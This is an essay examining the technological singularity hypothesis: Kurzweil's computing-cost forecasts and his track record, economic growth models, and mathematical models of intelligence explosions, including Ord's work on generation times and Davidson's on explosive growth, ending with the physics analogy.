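Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, turned a similar idea into a formula. An artificial mind needs many skills, and its shortfall in each shrinks exponentially as researchers work on it. But research also uncovers new skills nobody knew were necessary. Vision, for instance, has split into separate problems of colour, motion, depth and face recognition. In one of their examples, the number of skills grows by a fifth every five years. After a century there are 38 skills, and the total shortfall is more than ten times what it was at the start.

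The result depends on adding up the shortfalls. In the same example, the average shortfall per skill drops to about half and then stays there, which describes a field that keeps improving at everything it has studied for long. If later discoveries matter less, as Plebe and Perconti allow in a second version, the total hardly grows.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He had already given his main reason for optimism in his reply to Kelly, where he argued that the brain's design is less complex than it looks because it must fit in the genome, which compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He expected researchers to work out within about twenty years how the brain's several hundred regions operate.

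The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could put into the brain's design, but it is a weaker guide to how hard that design is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet someone who knows only the rules still has almost everything to learn about playing well. The genome also works only through the proteins and cells it helps to produce, an objection the biologist PZ Myers raised in the exchange with Kurzweil discussed in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

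Twenty years later, neuroscientists are still far from explaining the whole human brain. In 2024 they published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience, the route Kurzweil had expected to matter most, would progress slowly. But AI improved enormously without a full understanding of the brain, because engineers trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of copying the brain region by region. Those networks borrowed only a few general ideas from biology.

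A version of the objection now applies to AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, summarises the dispute. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that each gain in AI capability produces a smaller speed-up in research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. The evaluation group METR, however, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that progress accelerated in late 2025. It guessed that AI itself contributed about 80% of the acceleration.

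These findings can all be true. If each discovery takes twice as much work as the last, but the amount of work available triples in the meantime, discoveries still come faster. The rising difficulty determines how quickly research effort must grow for discovery to keep speeding up, and that effort now includes work done by machines.

### Cheaper computing and the wider economy

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) took Moore's law more seriously than anything else in Kurzweil's book and asked how it would affect the economy. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. Transport had hardly improved even though communications had changed radically, so fast progress in one sector evidently didn't spread to all the others.

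Quiggin thought that the outcome depended on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and they spend the same as before. Suppose that computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper, the result of ten halvings:

| Elasticity | Amount bought | Total spending |
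|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 1/32 of the original |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times as much | 32 times the original |

In the first case, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy keeps growing at its old pace. In the last case, computing makes up more and more of the economy, and the economy's growth rate approaches that of the computer industry. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 would let the economy keep growing at its usual rate of about 3% a year.

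Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the figure was slightly above 1. It might stay close to 1 partly because some problems need ever more computing power. In weather forecasting, he wrote, steady improvement takes exponentially more calculation. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most critics he would not rule out an economic boom driven by computing.

He reissued the review twice in the autumn of 2026. The October version, *The Singularity has been postponed*, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In the November introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the argument to AI companies, whose product is getting much cheaper while demand for it grows fast. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money invested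 in giant data centres would be lost, but he added that "no one can tell for sure".

His argument bears on Kurzweil's step from the curve of computing per dollar to a transformation of human life, not on the curve itself, because the knife-edge makes a large effect and a small one about equally easy to imagine. If AI can eventually do most kinds of work, the elasticity should be high, since people could use more computing almost everywhere. The size of the effect therefore depends on what the machines can do, which we can't determine from the price of computing.

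### How far a trend can be trusted

Tyler Emerson, one of Quiggin's first readers, defended Kurzweil in the comments. He said that computing had improved exponentially for a century, and that anyone expecting it to slow needed extraordinary evidence. Another reader replied that many things continue for centuries and then stop.

Researchers can measure how often technological trends continue. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took historical costs for 53 technologies and, for a series of past dates, forecast later costs using only the earlier figures. This is a much harder test than drawing a line through data the forecaster has already seen.

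They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year the forecaster extends the trend. With shocks of about 20% and twenty past changes, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.6 after five years, 3.5 after twenty and 9 after forty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, which make long forecasts less accurate.

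The faster a technology's cost falls, the less an error in forecasting that cost affects the forecast date. If the cost halves every year, a factor of 9 is only about three years of progress. For solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10% a year after 1980, it is about twenty-one. Kurzweil tended to forecast fast-moving technologies, so errors in cost shifted his dates less, as long as the trend continued.

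Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were not big or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found no single law of progress that applied to everything. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, with the rate for each technology staying roughly constant. At the slowest rate, performance takes about 23 years to double. This variation is evidence against treating computing as typical of technology.

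Kurzweil's twentieth-century curve for computing holds up quite well. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over long periods, including one by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues in 2011, found growth faster than exponential. They suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over fifty years or less. The computer scientist Jim Gray described much the same pattern in *What Next?* (1999), where he estimated that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

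Gray drew three separate straight lines where Kurzweil drew one smooth curve. Both describe the past about equally well, but only the smooth curve implies that doubling times will keep shrinking. The three lines don't show whether doubling times will change again.

Some researchers doubted the fast recent rate. The economist Arnold Kling reported an argument by Ilkka Tuomi that computing data fit a doubling time closer to three years. A billionfold improvement would then take about ninety years instead of thirty. Tuomi also argued that computers improve because people demand better ones, not through a momentum of their own. Farmer and Lafond mention a related test that compared Moore's law with Wright's law, in which costs fall as manufacturers gain experience from producing more. The two laws forecast about equally well. If production experience is the real cause, the trend will last only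 as long as production keeps growing.

### Computing per dollar after 2005

Kurzweil's formula gives a figure for every year, so it is easy to check. According to the formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys should have grown about 27,000-fold between 2006 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released in those years and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which is a 64-fold increase over the period.

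The gap is smaller for AI because designers have built chips that do low-precision arithmetic much faster. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $999 graphics card that performs about 6 × 10¹³ operations per second in ordinary arithmetic and, by Nvidia's most generous measure, 1.8 × 10¹⁵ in the least precise kind. According to the website Fourmilab's review of his book, Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ operations per second, by around 2020. Five years after that date, the card fell short by a factor of 6 to 170, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 changes this by less than a factor of two.

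Total computing power has grown much faster than computing per dollar. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is a 2.5-fold increase each year. Cheaper computing can explain only part of this. If speed per dollar still doubles every two and a half years, it rises by about a third each year, so spending has to nearly double annually to account for the rest. Growth that depends on increased spending can stop when investors lose patience, well before engineers reach any physical limit.

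### The forecast record and 2029

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to assess the predictions independently, and they found about as many wrong as right. Armstrong thought this record was rather good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

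In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers returned scores, and they judged a prediction plainly false in more than half of their verdicts. One failed prediction was that a $4,000 computer would have the power of a human brain. Volunteers can be too strict about wording, just as Kurzweil can be too lenient, but strict scoring less easily explains why accuracy fell from the earlier set of predictions to this one. The fall fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead, although most of these predictions concerned products and habits, which depend on what people will want as well as what engineers can build.

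Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him $10,000 that no machine would pass for human before 2030. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took one language model for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to identify the machine.

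People often describe 2029 as a date for human-level AI in general. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, writes that Kurzweil tied the date to machines capable of a trillion operations per second, but that can't be the right threshold, because a supercomputer had reached that speed by 1997, two years before the prediction.

Leading AI researchers now give dates similar to Kurzweil's. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, or by late 2029. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028. Most experts in 2005 would have considered Kurzweil's date absurdly early, and he deserves credit for keeping to it.

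The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Legg has said that he formed his expectation of about 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his forecast partly derives from Kurzweil's. He and Hassabis also lead a company that is trying to build such a system. They do, however, have daily experience of how capable the machines have become, which Kurzweil lacked.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will have come by a different route than Kurzweil described. Computing per dollar fell far behind his curve, and nobody reverse-engineered the brain. Companies made up much of the difference by spending more and finding training methods that worked without a theory of the mind.

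Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends more directly on the curve, because it requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Starting from the most favorable figure for the 2025 graphics card and doubling every sixteen months, the rate in his 2024 book, computing per dollar would reach that level in about 2072. At the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics processors, it would take until about 2114.

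## Whether growth could really reach infinity, 1985 to 2026

Kurzweil's curves are finite at every date, but other forecasters have written equations in which machines that do research push some quantity to infinity within years. An early example is *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting where AI began as a field. Solomonoff supposed that machines had become as capable as human scientists and asked what would happen if people kept buying more of them.

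Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines. Both c and x start at 1, and

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac.

Spending adds machine researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The researchers make computing cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a community of fixed size would double x every four years, roughly the pace of his time. Combining the equations gives

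dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² makes growth almost hyperbolic near the end, as in the 1960 population equation. The time until c becomes infinite changes less than proportionally with spending. It is about four and a half years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it is 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

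In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, this community of machines would reach infinite size in about 2036. By his equation, it would be only ten times its starting size 14 months before that date, and 100 times about six weeks before.

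He didn't expect growth to reach infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling, which had so far required one radically new technology after another. He could see several more coming, but for anything beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for a hundredfold increase in the community, enough to do a century of science in a year.

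A simpler argument has become better known. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that machines do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Ord credits this toy model to Solomonoff, whose equations are more complicated and include money. In the simple version, growth reaches infinity because every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took 50% more work than the last, the waits would start at 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years, and growth would reach infinity after eight years. If each took twice as much work as the last, every wait would be two years, and growth would be exponential.

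In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), AI grows exponentially while people do the engineering and hyperbolically once it overtakes them. He assumed that the brain has a hundred times the power of the best computers and that processor performance doubles every 18 months. AI then matches the brain after about ten years and becomes infinite two years later. Misjudging the brain's power by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years. But the infinity depends on how AI's growth responds to the engineer's intelligence, and Kendiukhov showed that a logarithmic response would not produce one. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, he thought that past data could not show which response was right.

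### The long-run record

The economist Michael Kremer found evidence of runaway growth in the distant past. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he studied world population from one million BC to 1990. For most of that time, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth.

His explanation was that more people have more ideas. Let L be the population and A the level of technology, and suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Technology then grows at the percentage rate gL, where g is a constant. Suppose also that better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer, so that income per head stays at subsistence level. With a fixed amount of land, L is then proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra workers add to output. It follows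 that

growth rate of population = gL/(1 − α).

Neither half of the feedback between population and technology would produce faster-than-exponential growth alone. A constant number of inventors would produce exponential progress, and a population with fixed technology would stop growing.

Kremer also tested his mechanism in a way that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If people are the source of ideas, the larger populations should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had simpler tools than the mainland, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This is better evidence for his mechanism than a good fit to population estimates,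 but five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

The mechanism stopped working when richer people began to have fewer children, because more technology no longer meant proportionally more inventors. Kremer allowed for this in a version of his model.

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar rule to the output of the world economy from 10,000 BC to 2019. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he found that the growth rate rose about 46% with each doubling of output. Because his model includes random shocks, it gives a range of dates for infinite output that spans decades, with a median of 2047.

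Recent growth has been too slow to fit this projection. If the growth rate is proportional to output to the power 0.55, meaning it rises 46% each time output doubles, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(0.55 × the current growth rate). Reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 would therefore require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but the world economy grew by about 3%. Starting from 3%, the same rule gives a date of about 2080, and the actual growth rate hasn't been rising as the rule requires.

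The early data are also weak. For most of history, figures for world output are little more than estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income per head, so Roodman's series isn't independent of Kremer's. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources to the model, it could collapse as well as explode.

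The economist William Nordhaus looked instead for signs of an approaching singularity in recent statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he reasoned that growth could accelerate without limit if computers and other capital substituted easily for labour. As computing got cheaper, firms would use more of it in place of people, more income would go to the owners of capital, and investment would speed up growth. These changes should appear in the statistics long before a singularity.

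Two of Nordhaus's tests passed, since capital's share of national income was rising and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. But both were rising so slowly that a singularity would be a century or more away. The other tests failed because productivity growth was not speeding up, wages weren't growing faster, and capital was not rising quickly relative to output. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Kendiukhov objects that the tests don't distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a date from growth that merely speeds up. They can still test the weaker claim that growth is speeding up, and if it isn't, the economy can't be following a hyperbola. However, Nordhaus's data come from before AI systems could do much research, so they would not have revealed a feedback that hadn't started yet.

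In Kremer's model, rising income stopped producing more researchers once people began having fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore that link, because anyone with enough computing power can copy machine researchers.

### Does a better designer build a proportionally better designer?

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice within decades more. He allowed that "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop, could prevent this.

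The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers didn't need this to continue forever, because a hundred such steps would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000.

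He also explained how the thesis could fail, for example if each generation gained only half as much as the one before. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answered 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

The same paper repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach teachers better than anyone now alive, those teachers could teach still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains set a limit that no teacher can change. A machine that redesigns machines can change the corresponding limit, at least for a while, but the parody shows that being able to apply a task to itself doesn't guarantee an explosion.

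Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from Yudkowsky's "speed explosion" and said either could happen without the other. If each generation took the same time and were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow exponentially but never become infinite. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, although Chalmers thought the laws of physics would prevent this.

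Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave five reasons to doubt that such growth would last:

- Extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Energy, capital and the size of atoms limit hardware.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find includes drug research and Moore's law. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reaches infinity because he assumed that improvement becomes easier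 in proportion to a system's intelligence. He supported this assumption with the idea that Moore's law had needed roughly constant effort, and Thorstad used the 18-fold figure against him.

That is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but it weakens the series that adds up to four years much less. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the period, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. With that correction, the waits are 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, which add up to 4.7 years. The infinity would disappear only if each doubling of speed took at least twice as much work as the one before.

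Bottlenecks are a bigger problem. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Moore's law needed new factories and equipment as well as researchers, and faster thinking would not shorten physical steps in construction, such as waiting for concrete to set.

Thorstad's claim about intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. He cited evidence that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in chess ratings, among other measures. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A player 400 points stronger than an opponent has odds of ten to one, and a player 800 points stronger has odds of a hundred to one, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Thorstad also invited believers to name a performance measure that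 rises exponentially. METR has since found one in its "time horizon", which measures the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take people. The tasks cover a fairly narrow range of work, and a system could do all of them reliably but still lack other abilities.

Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing's design abilities differed only slightly from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The difference in ability was also not obviously small. Thorstad is right that the example can't support a long run of proportional gains, but his case against such gains is also incomplete, because his reasons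 don't establish the level at which growth would stop.

### Between exponential and infinite

Ord's August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies his general test for a blow-up to machine intelligence. When a system's capability A grows at speed f(A), it reaches infinity in finite time if f(A) stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. Economists usually assume that f(A) is a power of A. Under that assumption, the integral is finite for any exponent above 1, so growth faster than any exponential always reaches infinity in finite time.

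Ord shows that this result comes from considering only powers of A. If f(A) is A log A, growth is double exponential. If it is A log A log log A, growth is triple exponential, and the pattern continues with further logarithms. Growth under these rules never reaches infinity in finite time, but it does if the last factor is raised to any power above 1. Slow growth over some range of A doesn't prevent this, as long as f(A) never falls to zero, because faster growth elsewhere can make up for it.

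In these equations, only a very narrow range of growth is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. The range becomes much wider when the equations include the time that improvements take.

### Loops that take time

If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback raises the volume in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. AI feedback also happens in steps. A model can help design its successor, but the successor has to exist before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time".

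Suppose first that the generation time is fixed. The rule becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

where Aₙ is capability after n loops. No choice of f can now produce an infinity at a date. Only finitely many loops fit into the time before any date, and each adds a finite amount. The table applies this to the hyperbolic rule f(A) = 0.02A², starting from 1:

| Year | Continuous growth | One loop a year |
|---|---|---|
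| 40 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| 49 | 50 | 14 |
| 50 | infinite | 18 |
| 55 | no value | 575 |
| 60 | no value | about 2 × 10³⁶ |

The stepwise version soon grows double exponentially, with the number of digits roughly doubling every year, but it always stays finite. Growth also stays finite if loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because it can't be faster than if every loop took that minimum.

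Ord next lets the generation time shrink without limit. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth loop and ΔAₙ for the gain from it. His Singularity Theorem states that A becomes infinite at a date if and only if

- the loop times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow beyond every limit.

If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, capability has a ceiling even after infinitely many loops. If the loop times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before that date.

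Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Nothing can compensate for failing this condition.

In one example, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits after four loops, which take about two years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so only a finite number of loops fit into any period, about 12,000 in the first ten years. Capability is then too large to write in ordinary notation, but it is still finite.

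In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, so the gains keep shrinking. The loop times now add up to about 100.6 years, at which point capability becomes infinite. Capability has risen by only 10 after nearly ten years, and by about 1,050 one day before it becomes infinite. Almost all of the growth depends on fitting an unlimited number of loops into the final moments.

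No physical process could do this. In the second example, more than thirty years before the infinity, the loops become shorter than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the scale at which physicists' present theories of space and time stop working. By then, capability has increased by less than 120.

So whether growth reaches infinity depends almost entirely on how quickly the loops shorten, and hardly at all on how much each one achieves. The series that adds up to four years passes both tests, because the waits halve and the speed keeps doubling. Moravec, whose equations for computing power Kurzweil had resisted, worked out how much slower the speedup could be and still reach infinity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the original, and the first loop takes two years, all the loops together take about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

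Doubling time can't replace generation time here. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares capability, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, so capability remains finite at any given date.

### Why Davidson and colleagues get an infinity more easily

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found conditions under which automated research leads to a blow-up, and these are easier to meet than Ord's. In their model of several research sectors, progress in one makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research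 and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

Ord reduces the idea to a single equation. Economists often write the growth of knowledge as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

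Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the amount of research labour is CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

Efficiency becomes infinite in finite time whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.3. If efficiency is growing at a rate of 100% a year at the start, it becomes infinite after 3.3 years. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.9 and efficiency never becomes infinite.

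This equation treats the feedback as continuous, so an improvement begins to produce further improvements at once, and infinitely many can build on one another before a given date. Ord assumes that each improvement has to go around a loop, which takes time. Growth can therefore reach infinity in Davidson and colleagues' model if the returns to research are strong enough, but in Ord's model the time each loop takes must also shrink towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely.

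The results are compatible because they follow from different assumptions. The continuous equation is a good approximation while each loop brings only a small gain, as the early part of the table shows. It fails when capability would have to multiply within a single loop. If training a new model takes at least three months, for instance, only 24 generations fit into six years. Doubling capability 24 times multiplies it by nearly 17 million, which is a finite increase but still a worrying one.

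Ord's assumption seems more realistic near the end. AI improvement loops take anywhere from seconds, for a system that rewrites the program around a fixed model, to months for training a model and decades for developing a new way of printing chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of useful changes if the slower parts stayed the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and in its model the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when research is very fast. It also finds that companies that share improvements could together set off a self-amplifying process that none of them could start alone.

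Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are for acceleration, which can continue without growth ever reaching infinity. If these odds are right, chip production is the feedback most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is also one of the slowest because it includes building factories.

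Another question is what is growing. Ord calls the efficiency model a "labour explosion" because it multiplies researchers without making any of them more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Even if efficiency rose enormously, the tasks AI couldn't do could hold up progress. Davidson and colleagues partly answer this concern by finding that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Ord treats the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound, because machine researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

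### Where the equations would fail

People who build such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before they reach infinity. Solomonoff expected this in 1985, and Kendiukhov wrote that AI cannot reach an infinite level in practice. Ord thinks a hyperbola may still describe part of an intelligence explosion better than an exponential. Because a hyperbola rises so steeply, it might cover a very large range of capabilities even if it fits for only a short time.

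He expects the generation time to reach its minimum before capability reaches its ceiling. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As machines took over the work, generations would shorten and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off in an S-curve.

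A minimum loop time removes the infinity from the four-year series, but growth is still fast. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take just under four years and multiply speed by 32. After that, speed doubles every month, and a year later it is about 131,000 times the original. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

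Several things could limit growth. There may be a limit to what any reasoner can work out, and silicon chips and neural networks may stop improving well before they reach it. AI may also lack data on some subjects and would still need to run experiments to get them. The supply of energy and matter also limits growth. The solar system has only one star, and a civilisation that spreads outwards at a constant speed can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. The annual growth rate of that volume is three divided by the number of years since the civilisation set out, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

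## How well the analogy with physics holds

If technological growth stays finite, the comparison with general relativity has to depend on some other similarity. Between 2007 and 2012, several writers tried to classify the meanings of "technological singularity", and their classifications show which meanings draw on physics.

On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007, Yudkowsky counted a meaning of "singularity" as a school of thought only if it had premises that led to a conclusion. Accelerating change, an unforeseeable future and an intelligence explosion qualified. He excluded the older idea that the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows, because no conclusion follows from that definition. He called the belief in an unforeseeable future the "Event Horizon" school and said that this was the word's original meaning. It is the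 only one of the three schools that depends on the analogy with black holes.

Sandberg kept more meanings of "singularity", including a phase transition, in which a new kind of organisation takes over, as when single cells first combined into animals, and a "complexity disaster", in which a more connected society becomes both more productive and less stable until it reaches a crisis. The only person he could name who might believe in infinite progress was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose technological singularity is, unusually, also a gravitational one. Tipler supposed that the universe will collapse and that its inhabitants will process information faster and faster as it does. The collapse would take a finite time by the clock, but the inhabitants would have infinitely many thoughts and never experience the end. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding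 up, so the collapse that Tipler's theory requires now looks unlikely.

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) brought together believers and critics and asked them, among other things, whether "singularity" was an appropriate term. In the introduction, Eden and his co-authors settled on two defining features, acceleration, in which some quantity grows faster and faster, and discontinuity, in which human history reaches a turning point. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) added superintelligence, which the earlier definition had assumed. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think the next step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

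Eden and colleagues thought that writers had chosen the word "singularity" less for its mathematical meaning than for its connection with black holes. Density and curvature become infinite or meaningless at the centre of a black hole, and they suggested that IQ might become meaningless for superintelligent minds. The event horizon hides what is behind it, and such minds might likewise hide the future from people. Eden describes gravitational singularities as "better known as black holes", which conflates the singularity with the black hole around it. He also uses the horizon to explain the discontinuity in the technological singularity, although a traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole would notice no sudden change.

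### Hesse's way of checking an analogy

In the 1960s the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out how to check a comparison like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, she listed the features of the two things in parallel columns. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already named the possible results. The positive analogy is the set of points on which the two are known to agree, the negative analogy is the set on which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the set on which nobody yet knows whether they agree.

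Hesse's standard example was a gas pictured as a crowd of billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, but they aren't red or shiny. The useful properties are those that physicists don't yet know whether molecules share, because they give physicists something to investigate. The analogy may hold or fail for these properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen and failed for atoms with more than one electron.

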